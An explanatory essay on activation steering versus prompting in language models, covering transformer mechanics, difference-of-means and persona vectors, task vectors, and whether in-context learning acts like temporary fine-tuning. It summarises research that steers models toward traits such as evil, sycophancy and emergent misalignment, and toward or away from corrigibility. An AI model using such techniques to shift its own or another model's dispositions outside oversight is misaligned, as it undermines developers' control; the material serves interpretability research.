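# Prompts and activation steering: whether both change a language model's internal state in the same way, and whether only one engages its reasons

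## How prompts and steering vectors change what happens inside a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that govern the calculation. People can change a trained model's behaviour by training it further, which changes the weights, or by influencing it while it runs, which leaves the weights alone. They usually influence a running model through the prompt, the text it reads before it answers, which may contain instructions, examples, evidence or arguments. A less familiar method is activation steering, which adds a chosen list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's intermediate results. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat prompting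 and steering as alternative ways to control one system and ask whether a single theory covers both.

Most people think giving a person an argument is very different from altering her brain chemistry, even if she ends up acting the same way. Prompting a model seems like giving it an argument, while applying a steering vector seems more like altering brain chemistry. Yet both change the same numbers inside the model. Whether the distinction still applies depends a good deal on how the model works internally.

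### One token through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, the standard architecture for such systems (Jurafsky and Martin 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. A vector is a list of numbers, and it can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Each token then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes an output from the current vector and adds it back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in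 large ones. An activation is a vector that the model computes in this way for one token at one layer.

The embedding of "its" is the same in every sentence, so in the unfinished sentence "The bank raised its", it provides little information about the next token. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers could only guess the next token from the present one, for example guessing "Obama" after "Barack" because it often follows. To do better, the model has to bring information from "bank" and "raised" into the residual stream of "its", which it does through attention.

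An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies every token's residual stream by three learned matrices and so gets three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token up to and including the current one. (A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it comes out large when the vectors point the same way.) In the equations of *The Transformer*, a chapter of the same textbook, the head divides each of these scores by the square root of the key's length and passes them through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The result is a weighted sum:

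attention result for token *i* = Σ (over *j* ≤ *i*) weight(*i*, *j*) × value(*j*)

For example, if "bank" and "its" were the only tokens and their scores were 1.1 and 0, the softmax would give them weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. The head would mix their values in those proportions, multiply the mixture by one more matrix, and add the result to the residual stream of "its". The condition *j* ≤ *i* means that a later token never alters an earlier one.

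The next layer is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small conventional neural network. It processes each token's vector separately, without access to the others, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. It also adds its result to the stream. Attention and MLP layers alternate through the model, with 96 pairs in GPT-3. After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by an unembedding matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next one.

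Components at different layers and positions affect one another only through the residual stream, a point that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. So with the weights fixed, anything that changes the model's next-token probabilities must change the stream somewhere. Elhage and colleagues add that information in the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it.

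### Where a prompt enters and where a vector enters

A prompt enters the model as input tokens, before the first layer. Putting the sentence "Answer as a pirate would" before a question gives the model several more tokens to process, each with its own embedding and residual stream. The question's tokens start from the same embeddings as before, apart from their shift in position, but attention then changes their residual streams. At every attention layer, the model now also compares their queries with the new tokens' keys and mixes in some of the new tokens' values.

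Suppose we add an earlier token to the example above, with a score of 1.1, the same as "bank". The attention weights become roughly 0.43 for the new token, 0.43 for "bank" and 0.14 for "its". The new token contributes its own value and also reduces the weight on the others. The size of both effects depends on the query of the later token attending to it, so one instruction can affect different later tokens quite differently. The prompt's writer chooses the words, but the model's stored weights determine the resulting shift. Researchers call a change in behaviour produced this way in-context learning, since the stored weights don't change.

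A steering vector enters further up, and no text carries it. Someone with access to the model's internals picks a layer and one or more token positions, lets the model run as far as that layer, and replaces the activation *h* with

*h* + α*v*

where *v* is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way. The remaining layers then run as they normally would on the altered activation. An ordinary customer who can only send text to a model over the internet has no means of doing this.

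One-shot steering adds the vector once, at chosen positions, while persistent steering adds it at every position as the model writes. Even a one-shot addition affects later positions, because later tokens can attend to the altered ones. The model's output also becomes its input, so a first word produced under steering influences the second.

Steering is less dependable than the formula makes it look. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small open models, covering 150 target concepts and 50 prompts. As α grew, fewer answers missed the concept but more were incoherent, so the success rate rose and then fell. Overall success rates ranged from about 11% to 23%, depending on the model and how the researchers built the vector. The best strength varied widely between concepts, and tuning it case by case can improve on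 these averages. Surface features such as emojis and capital letters were harder to induce than a persona or a topic.

### Building a vector from two sets of texts

The commonest recipe is the difference of means. Collect texts that show some property and texts that lack it or show its opposite, say polite and rude replies. Run each text through the model and record the activation at a fixed layer and position. Average the activations within each set and subtract one average from the other:

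*v* = (mean of *h* over texts with the property) − (mean of *h* over texts without it)

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two polite replies produce the activations (2, 0) and (4, 2), and two rude ones produce (0, 2) and (2, 0). The means are (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the steering vector is their difference, *v* = (2, 0). The second entry varies from text to text, but its average is the same in both sets, so it cancels. If the model's activation on an unrelated question is (0, 4), adding half of *v* gives (0, 4) + (1, 0) = (1, 4), which moves the first entry towards the polite replies and leaves the second unchanged.

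Subtraction only removes what the two sets have in common. If the polite replies are also longer, part of *v* will represent length. In 2016, researchers working on image generators found that a "smile vector" built from photographs of celebrities also made faces less masculine, because the women in the collection smiled more often than the men. Careful researchers therefore match the two sets closely. They also check that the effect comes from the vector's direction and not just from the disturbance of adding any vector. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of the same magnitude as controls.

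### From "Love" minus "Hate" to persona vectors

Researchers were doing arithmetic on meanings before large language models existed. In 2013 they found that vectors for single words supported analogies, so that the step from "man" to "woman" roughly matched the step from "king" to "queen". In 2022 researchers made the first steering vectors for language models using an automated search, which adjusted a vector until adding it made the model produce a particular sentence. They had to run a new search for every vector.

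Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made steering vectors without the search. They took two short prompts, "Love" and "Hate", padded the shorter one so that both had the same number of tokens, ran the model on each, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first at a chosen layer. They then scaled the difference and added it to the activations at the start of an unrelated prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult. With the vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In another test on GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion weights), adding a vector made from the word "weddings" at the best layer raised how often the model mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

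One version of *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* reported record results at making text less toxic and at turning negative text positive, but a later version withdrew that claim. On one toxicity test, steering improved on the unsteered model by 20%, compared with 29% for the best rival method, and it made the text less fluent. The later version still says that steering may draw out abilities that prompting cannot, but acknowledges that prompting is more flexible and takes fewer resources.

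A steering vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the answer "A" and the other with "B". One answer showed the behaviour of interest and the other showed its opposite. They recorded the activation at the answer letter, took the mean difference, and added the result at every position after the user's prompt, which makes this a persistent method.

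They also combined steering with a system prompt, which is standing instructions placed before the conversation. On questions about corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, the 13-billion-weight model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 with neither. Steering alone raised that to 0.83, a system prompt alone to 0.79, and the two together to 0.93. But on the same model, adding the vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, slightly lowered the score, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

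Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, bring the two channels closer still, because their raw material is a pair of opposed system prompts. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, follow that method and set it out step by step:

1. For each trait, write five instructions that ask for it and five that ask for its opposite. One of the instructions for "optimistic" tells the model to highlight the potential for positive outcomes.
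2. Have the model answer 20 questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Let a second model grade the answers, and keep those that score at least 50 out of 100 both for showing the trait and for coherence.
4. Average the activations over the tokens of each answer, and subtract the mean for the opposite trait from the mean for the trait.
5. Drop the instructions, and add the resulting vector at a layer about halfway up the model.

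Wu and Henriksson used the vectors on school exam questions. Models steered towards "evil" graded answers more harshly, and models steered towards "optimistic" graded more leniently. On the smallest of the three models, even steering towards "factual" lowered the quality of its answers. *PERSONA* (2026) uses a language model to write the opposed prompts from a description of the trait, and the resulting vectors still worked well when a small open model wrote them.

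How well a steering vector works depends heavily on where researchers record the activations used to build it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) varied only that point and kept everything else fixed. Some vectors came from prompts that asked for a behaviour, such as heavy use of emojis, with the activation recorded at the last token before the model would begin to answer. These succeeded 48% of the time on average. Vectors averaged over answers that already displayed the behaviour, with no instruction attached, succeeded 20% of the time. Ye and colleagues conclude that capturing what the model is about to do matters more for a good vector than the presence of the behaviour in the text. Chen and colleagues had reached a different conclusion for a small set of persona traits, so the question is not settled. If Ye and colleagues are right, some of the most effective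 steering vectors capture the state that an instruction puts a model in just before it acts.

Besides contrasting texts, researchers can get steering vectors from probes and sparse autoencoders, both of which *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) reviews. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect from an activation whether a concept is present. Its learned weights give a direction that researchers can add to activations, as Fan and colleagues did for half of their comparison. Sparse autoencoders need no labelled examples. They learn to rebuild each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large set, and a researcher can add one that seems to represent a concept.

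Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, made a steering vector by comparing two models instead of two sets of texts. They trained a copy of a model on insecure computer code, ran the original and the copy on the same 6,000 prompts, and averaged the differences between their activations. Adding that average to the original model's activations temporarily reproduces some of the effects of the extra training.

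### Engaging reasons and bypassing them

To engage someone's reasons is to influence her by giving her considerations that she weighs in her own reasoning. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to lend her brother money, and a cousin tells her that her brother had repaid his last two loans on time. She weighs this against her rent and how much she can spare, and makes the loan. The cousin influenced her decision, but she reached it through her own reasoning, and she could have decided against the loan if her rent had been higher.

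To bypass someone's reasons is to change her beliefs, values or conduct without going through her reasoning. Suppose the cousin says nothing and slips a drug into her tea that makes her more trusting. She makes the same loan to her brother, and may even explain it sensibly afterwards. But the cousin gave her nothing to consider, and the drug would have pushed her towards lending whether or not her brother had ever repaid anyone.

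Philosophers disagree about exactly what counts as bypassing, but the cases of the two cousins differ enough to show the contrast. For a language model, "reasons" means considerations that its own processing takes up and weighs in reaching an answer. This definition leaves open whether the model is conscious or has interests of its own.

At first sight a prompt that contains evidence resembles the honest cousin, and a steering vector resembles the drug. The mechanics described above give rise to an argument against drawing the line there:

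1. Direct intervention on an agent's inner workings is objectionable because it bypasses the agent's reasons.
2. Prompts and steering vectors both change what a model does by shifting its activations.
3. If two influences work by the same means, then either both bypass the agent's reasons or neither does.
4. Therefore either prompts and steering vectors both bypass a model's reasons, or neither does.

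The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3, and premise 1 makes it morally significant. It implies that either prompts and steering vectors both bypass a model's reasons or neither does. If both do, then showing a model sound evidence is open to the same objection as adding a steering vector. If neither does, then that objection gives no ground for treating steering a model as worse than talking to it.

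## The case that a prompt is itself a form of activation steering

The argument for treating prompts and steering vectors alike assumes that they work by the same means. Showing that both shift activations doesn't establish this, because anything that changes a model's answer has to shift them. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) make the stronger claim that prompting is activation steering that the model performs on itself as it processes the prompt. They build on work by Dherin and colleagues, who showed that prompts, steering vectors and light fine-tuning can all be written mathematically as small changes to the weights.

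### Writing a prompt as an added vector

Heyman and Vandeputte give the model a question together with an extra instruction, for example to flatter the user, and keep the answer. They then run the model on the same question and the same answer, word for word, with the instruction left out. Each token of the answer now has two activations at every layer, one from each run. The difference between them is the instruction's contribution:

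Δ = (activation with the instruction) − (activation without it)

Adding the difference, Δ, to the activation without the instruction gives exactly the activation with it. If someone removed the instruction and added the right Δ at the last layer, the model would assign the same probabilities to the next token as it did with the instruction.

Suppose the answer begins "What a brilliant question", and each activation has only two entries. At "brilliant", the activation is (3, 1) with the instruction and (1, 1) without it, so Δ is (2, 0). At "a", it is (1.1, 4) with the instruction and (1, 4) without it, so Δ is (0.1, 0).

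So far this is bookkeeping. An engineer could also subtract the activations of a working model from those of a model running on a faulty memory chip, and write the fault as a Δ. Nobody would conclude that hardware faults and instructions are the same kind of thing. The claim becomes interesting only if Δ is simple enough for an ordinary steering vector to replace it, and Heyman and Vandeputte state two assumptions under which it would be:

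1. Δ points in the same direction at every token, so that only its size can vary.
2. Δ has the same size at every token.

If both held, Δ would be one fixed vector, and a prompt would do the same thing as persistent steering. The first assumption has some support, since researchers have found directions in activation space that correspond to many traits, and a model may well use those directions when it follows an instruction. The second was false. When Heyman and Vandeputte prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, Δ was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, and it was similarly uneven for other traits and models. It was consistently larger at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards flattery or away from it. In the example above, the direction is the same at both tokens, but Δ is 20 times as long at "brilliant" as at "a".

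This fits the way attention works, since a token's own activation determines, through its query, how much it takes from an instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let a small function λ read each activation *h* and decide how strongly to steer there:

*h* + αλ(*h*)*v*

The function takes the dot product of *h* with a learned list of numbers, adds a constant, and sets any negative result to zero. The most direct version of the method trains λ and *v* together so that the steered activations come as close as possible to the prompted ones. It trains only on answers where the prompt worked, so the steering may work better than the prompt.

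They tested it on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) in three models. Other models graded the answers for the trait and for coherence. The scores below, out of 100, show how strongly the answers expressed the trait when steered and prompted answers were equally coherent.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
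| Constant vector trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained to imitate the prompt, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Letting the strength vary added between 9 and 25 points when the vector was applied at a single layer. It made little difference with a vector at every layer, where both constant and varying strengths did about as well as the prompt or better. One reason may be that the model partly corrects the error a constant vector introduces. Just after a constant vector was added at one layer, the activations were further from the prompted ones than they were without steering, but later layers brought them closer.

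The best evidence for the identity view comes from comparing steering with rewording a prompt. Two differently worded instructions to be sycophantic produce slightly different activations. From about the tenth layer of Llama-3.2-3B onwards, token-specific steering at all layers came closer to the original prompt's activations than an equivalent instruction did. If the two wordings count as the same influence, it is hard to deny that the steering does too, since its activations differ less from the original's.

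Steering worked less well for formatting instructions. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of them when prompted, 71.9% under the best token-specific method and 13.4% under a constant vector at one layer. On the three other models, the all-layer token-specific method came within four points of prompting. For several types of instruction, training hardly reduced the mismatch with the prompted activations, which suggests that Δ does not have a single direction for them and that the first assumption fails too. Some instructions also include a detail that varies, such as the number of sections, and a single vector for "write in sections" cannot specify that number. When those types were excluded, the all-layer method beat prompting on three of the four models.

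According to its conference summary, the method in *Steer Like the LLM* is limited to single instructions rather than full system prompts. The benchmarks cover traits, formats and concepts, and none gives the model evidence or an argument to consider. This gap is important because prompts containing evidence or arguments are the ones that most plausibly engage a model's reasons.

### Moving a task from one prompt to another

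Hendel, Geva and Globerson transferred part of a prompt's effect from one run of a model to another in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). Their prompts were made of examples, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". They wanted to know whether the examples leave a compact record of the task in the model.

Hendel and colleagues ran the model on the examples followed by an irrelevant query, "Plum", and copied the activation vector at the final arrow from a layer partway up. Then they ran the model on a new query and an arrow, without examples, and replaced the arrow's activation with the copied vector. Across 18 simple tasks, including translation, antonyms and capital cities, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the examples gave. With neither the examples nor the vector, the models reached only 10–20% accuracy. The vector could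 also override examples in the prompt. When the examples showed a model how to give the next letter of the alphabet, but the inserted vector was for capitalising letters, the model capitalised 77% of the time.

The vectors also had recognisable content. Hendel and colleagues converted them into scores over the vocabulary, as a model does with its last activation. For the vector for translating French into English, the word "English" scored highly, even though it appeared nowhere in the examples. Eric Todd and colleagues published a similar finding at about the same time and called their vectors function vectors.

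This is good evidence that a prompt can act through a state that someone could also install by hand. The tasks were easy, though, and every answer was a single token. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, give a reason to expect trouble with harder ones. They conjecture that a task vector works like one example blended from all the examples in the prompt. In a simplified transformer without the softmax, a model that learns from examples (*x*₁, *y*₁), (*x*₂, *y*₂) and so on makes a prediction for a new query *x* that is roughly proportional to

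*y*₁(*x*₁ · *x*) + *y*₂(*x*₂ · *x*) + …

Each example in the prompt contributes its answer to the prediction in proportion to how closely its question resembles the query. Blending the examples into one leaves a single term, so every prediction is a multiple of the same blended answer. Dong and colleagues devised a set of one-to-one mappings that no such predictor can learn, and confirmed that task vectors fail on them in real language models. Inserting several vectors at once improved results across a range of tasks. A single vector probably works for capital cities because the weights already store the capitals, so the vector only has to indicate which kind of fact to retrieve.

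### Matching a prompt token inside one attention head

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, ask when a steering vector can exactly reproduce what an added prompt token does inside an attention head. A small example, which uses the attention weights before the softmax divides them by their total, shows how this can happen.

Suppose a later token attends to two earlier ones, A and B, each with weight 1 and value 0. Someone adds a prompt token with weight 1 and value 4. The head's output is the weighted average:

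(1 × 0 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 4) / 3 = 4/3

Now take the prompt token away and edit B, so that its weight is 2 and its value is 2:

(1 × 0 + 2 × 2) / 3 = 4/3

The later token receives the same number either way, because the edited B's weight is the sum of the weights of the original B and the prompt token, and its value is the weighted average of their values.

Zhu and Zhu prove that adding one vector to B's activation can always make this edit, on one condition. There must be a direction *z* that has no effect on a token's value but does affect how much weight the current query gives it. Their vector is

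*r* = [*a*ₚ / (*a*ᵦ + *a*ₚ)] (*h*ₚ − *h*ᵦ) + *cz*

where *h*ᵦ and *h*ₚ are the activations of B and the prompt token, and *a*ᵦ and *a*ₚ are their weights. The first part moves B some of the way towards the prompt token (halfway, in the example), which gives it the right value. The second part adds enough of *z* to correct the weight, and the value stays as it was.

The trouble starts when a new token arrives with a different query. Suppose its query gives the prompt token a weight of 3, while A and B keep a weight of 1. The prompt now yields

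(1 × 0 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 4) / 5 = 12/5

The edited B still has a value of 2. If the new query gives it a weight *w*, the output is 2*w*/(1 + *w*), which is always less than 2 and so can't reach 12/5. An edit that produced a weight of 4 and a value of 3 would work, but it requires a different vector. The prompt token needs no adjustment, because the head computes its weight again for every query.

Zhu and Zhu work out which changes of query preserve the match between steering and the prompt. The match holds if the prompt token keeps its weight relative to B and steering multiplies B's weight by the same factor as before. For a one-token prompt, this rules out only one or two directions of change, so if the queries in a head have 128 entries, 126 or 127 dimensions remain safe. If the query moves outside them, the error is at most proportional to how far it has moved. But each further token in the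 prompt can rule out another direction, and a prompt of a few hundred tokens could in principle leave no safe direction. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the error grew as queries moved away from the safe set, and longer prompts tended to be harder to match. So a keyword should be easier to replace with a steering vector than a page of argument.

The theorem covers one head at one layer and holds every other activation fixed. Real layers have many heads, which all read the same edited activation. Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads in which each head has a vector that matches it, but no single vector matches both. In other cases, the mismatches cancel when the layer adds up its heads' outputs. They say they have not shown that prompting and steering are equivalent across a whole model. They also found that their constructed vectors point partly in the same direction as ordinary difference-of-means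 vectors for safety. They cite *Prompt-Activation Duality* (2026), in which Kang and colleagues try to improve steering by intervening on attention.

The theorem led Zhu and Zhu to ask whether steering could stop early, since a prompt is given once, at the start, while persistent steering is applied at every token. In what they call prefix steering, they add an ordinary steering vector at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four, and then stop. They tested this on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, and giving the final answer to a maths problem in one of two formats.

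Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout and did less damage to the models' general abilities. In one case, after steering at the last token of a request for drug synthesis instructions, the model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse with no further steering. In the maths tasks, steering briefly before the reasoning began still affected the format of the final answer. Prompting did well on positive writing, politeness and one of the formats, while steering had more effect on refusals and the other format.

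These results remove one apparent difference between the two methods, since the effect of steering can last after the steering stops. But once the model has written "Sorry", that word is part of the text it reads, and it may go on to refuse for the same reason it would if a person had typed the word. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments cannot distinguish this explanation from a lasting change in some internal state. If the written words cause most of the lasting effect, then brief steering behaves like a prompt because it makes the model write text that acts as one.

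### Why prompting often steers better

If prompting is a form of steering, it usually works better than the steering researchers do by hand. The standard comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tried to make two Gemma models work each of 500 concepts into their answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which falls sharply if any one is low.

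Prompting averaged 0.894, compared with 0.543 for the best steering method, which trains its vector on examples. Difference-of-means vectors averaged 0.239 and sparse autoencoders 0.165. Increasing the steering strength made answers less and less relevant to the instruction. Adding difference-of-means vectors was a poor way to get the model to use a concept, even though the same vectors were among the best tools for detecting whether a text contained it, with a score of 0.942 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

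Part of the gap came from the particular vectors. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled sparse autoencoder features more carefully, which brought their performance close to that of a light form of fine-tuning on the same benchmark. Heyman and Vandeputte's results are more informative about the cause. On the larger Gemma model, a difference-of-means vector at layer 20 scored 0.322. A constant vector at the same layer, trained to imitate prompted activations, scored 0.903, and letting its strength vary from token to token did not improve the score. The token-specific method at all layers scored 1.120, compared with 1.075 for the prompt. It also beat the prompt on the smaller model, by 0.871 to 0.731, though its answers were noticeably less relevant to the question.

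This result is fairly good support for the identity view. A defender can say that the usual vectors imitate a prompt's effect badly, and point out that better imitations close the gap. The result is weaker support for the emphasis on token-specific strength, because the larger gains on this benchmark came from learning a better direction and from steering at every layer.

Training probably explains some of the rest. Zhengxuan Wu, who co-wrote *AxBench*, remarks in *On representation steering* (2025) that developers train models heavily to follow written instructions. They don't normally train them to respond to vectors. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared four models before and after instruction training. Before instruction training, steering could bring a concept into the text but often made the text much less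 fluent. One model steered towards carrots repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Afterwards, steering hardly increased the concept's presence, while prompting worked well. This resistance can't be universal, because Heyman and Vandeputte's methods succeeded on instruction-trained models.

Steering sometimes works better than prompting. Macocco and colleagues found that all three of their steering methods were better than prompts at stopping models from producing toxic text. They used only simple prompts, so a more careful prompt might have done better, and they didn't test the removal of anything other than toxicity.

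These scores can't show whether prompting and steering are one kind of influence, because methods of the same kind can differ in quality, as a clear instruction and a muddled one do, and methods of different kinds can get the same result, as the honest cousin and the drug did. The scores do, however, rule out a simple version of the identity view, on which any vector for a concept is as good as a prompt about it.

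### What a vector inherits from the prompts behind it

Researchers compute many steering vectors from prompts, and those prompts can contain reasons. According to the argument from derivation, such a vector carries those reasons in compressed form, so steering with it engages the model's reasons if the original prompts did.

The main weakness of the difference-of-means method is that averaging loses most of the specific reasons in the prompts. Suppose researchers write 100 prompts that argue for telling the truth and 100 that argue for lying. One of the honest prompts explains that a patient needs the diagnosis to choose a treatment, and another that a buyer could die if nobody mentions the worn brakes. The difference of means keeps what the honest prompts share, which is probably a readiness to tell the truth. The patient and the brakes each appear in only one prompt, so each contributes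 a hundredth of the average. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that averaging also makes steering vectors more robust.

Chemists could examine many people who have just learned that a borrower repaid earlier loans, identify what their brains have in common, and make a drug that produces it. If the dishonest cousin puts this drug in the woman's tea, it may give her exactly the confidence that the honest cousin's report would have given her. The drug is also based on people who had good evidence. But she still doesn't know that her brother repaid two loans, and she can't ask whether he really did.

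A vector made from prompts can still contain more than a general push. Hendel and colleagues' vectors captured a rule, which the models applied correctly to words that weren't in the examples. But a rule for what to do is not a reason for doing it, and even the difference between two sections and three was hard to convey with a single vector. These vectors can also be less reliable than their origin in prompts might suggest. Cao and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues (2024) in which a vector that made sense on some inputs had little effect, or the opposite effect, on others.

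The argument from derivation is much stronger with the full Δ from a single prompt, applied at every token and every layer. Because nothing has been averaged away, this Δ includes whatever the model used from the sentence about the brakes to write that particular answer. But it fits only that question and answer. As with the edited token B when the query changed, the next question needs a new Δ, and getting it exactly means giving the model the prompt.

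## The case that a prompt works like temporary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples, and it changes a model's weights until someone undoes the change. Since 2022, several groups of researchers have argued that reading a prompt amounts to a brief fine-tuning that ends when the prompt is removed. If they are right, a prompt may not give a model reasons, since few people would say that a developer gives a model reasons by adjusting its weights.

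The first version of this argument was that a model runs a training algorithm on the examples in its prompt. The later version is only that some change to the model's weights would have the same effect as the prompt, whatever the model does internally.

### Gradient descent on the examples in a prompt

Developers usually train models by gradient descent. A program measures the model's error on some examples, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect that error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. In late 2022, three groups proposed that a transformer can do something similar while processing a prompt, using the examples in the prompt as training data.

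The simplest version of the case is in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022). For example, a model with one weight might predict *y* = *wx*, start at *w* = 0, and train on the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4). If the error is half the mean squared difference between prediction and answer, its gradient is the average of (*wx* − *y*)*x*, which at *w* = 0 is (−2 − 8)/2 = −5. One step at a learning rate of 0.4 moves *w* to 2, so the trained model predicts 6 for *x* = 3.

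Now leave *w* alone and let an attention head with no softmax read both examples and the query 3. With suitable matrices, the head multiplies each example's answer by the product of its question and the query, and adds up the results:

(0.4 / 2) × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 6

The head makes the same prediction as the trained model, though none of its weights have changed. (Dong and colleagues' analysis of task vectors starts from the same kind of sum.) Von Oswald and colleagues prove that one attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on any problem of this type. When they trained small attention-only models on such problems, the learned weights matched the ones they had constructed by hand. They expected this to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Akyürek and colleagues independently built a longer series of layers that also carries out a step of gradient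 descent (*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, 2022).

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to language models and called in-context learning "implicit finetuning". Their derivation also drops the softmax, but they tested the idea on two ordinary GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. On six classification tasks, they compared putting examples in the prompt with fine-tuning the model on the same examples. Fine-tuning corrected some of the model's mistakes, and on average the prompt corrected 86% of those mistakes in the smaller model and 89% in the larger. The two methods also shifted the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions. The average cosine similarity between the shifts was about 0.2, compared with about zero for random shifts and 1 for shifts in the same direction.

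These figures are weaker evidence than they look. On one sentiment task, the smaller model scored 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the prompt. A method that gets nearly everything right will also get right most of the examples that another method fixed, whether or not the two work in the same way.

### Objections from trained language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that two hypotheses are easy to confuse: that some set of transformer weights carries out gradient descent on a prompt, and that the weights of real language models do. The constructions prove the first. The supporting experiments mostly used models trained specifically to learn from examples in a fixed format, whereas real language models learn to predict ordinary text.

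The constructed weights also differ from those in real models. For a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the simplest construction requires more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, but the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. One of the constructed matrices depends on the number of examples in the prompt, and nobody has explained how fixed weights would adjust to that number.

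In Shen and colleagues' most direct test, changing the order of the examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt noticeably changed its predictions. Standard gradient descent averages the error over all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference. Some variants process examples in turn and can depend on order, but in-context learning was more sensitive to order than those variants. Fine-tuning also worked badly with few examples. On news classification, it reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%, roughly what a prompt achieved with far fewer.

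Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis, since they couldn't test every part of the network where gradient descent might occur. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) re-examined the same account.

More recent evidence also favours the critics. In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) gave Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models the same examples either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, then compared the models' activations as they answered. The activations were fairly similar in the first and last layers but differed in the middle ones, where the researchers expect a model to process the examples as a set.

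They then trained models to reproduce the activations that the prompt had caused, before fine-tuning them in the usual way. With four examples of a sentiment task, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 65.2% under ordinary fine-tuning to 90.4%, compared with 85.4% for the prompt. So changing a model's weights can come closer to a prompt's effect than ordinary fine-tuning does. The mismatch that Mishra and colleagues found seems to come from how fine-tuning normally works, and it doesn't show that weight changes can't reproduce a prompt's effect.

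### A weight change that replaces the context

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that for a transformer block (an attention layer followed by an MLP), there is always a weight change that has the same effect as the prompt. Their result doesn't depend on what algorithm the model has learned.

The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix *W*. Call the attention output for the current token *A* without the context and *A* + *d* with it. We want a change Δ*W* that makes up for the missing context:

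(*W* + Δ*W*)*A* = *W*(*A* + *d*)

Subtracting *WA* from both sides leaves Δ*W A* = *Wd*. Many matrices satisfy this equation. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

Δ*W* = (*Wd*)*A*ᵀ / ‖*A*‖²

Here *A*ᵀ is *A* written as a row, and ‖*A*‖² is the dot product of *A* with itself. Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*th entry of the column times the *j*th entry of the row. The formula works because multiplying Δ*W* by *A* produces the factor *A*ᵀ*A*, which equals ‖*A*‖² and cancels the denominator, leaving *Wd*.

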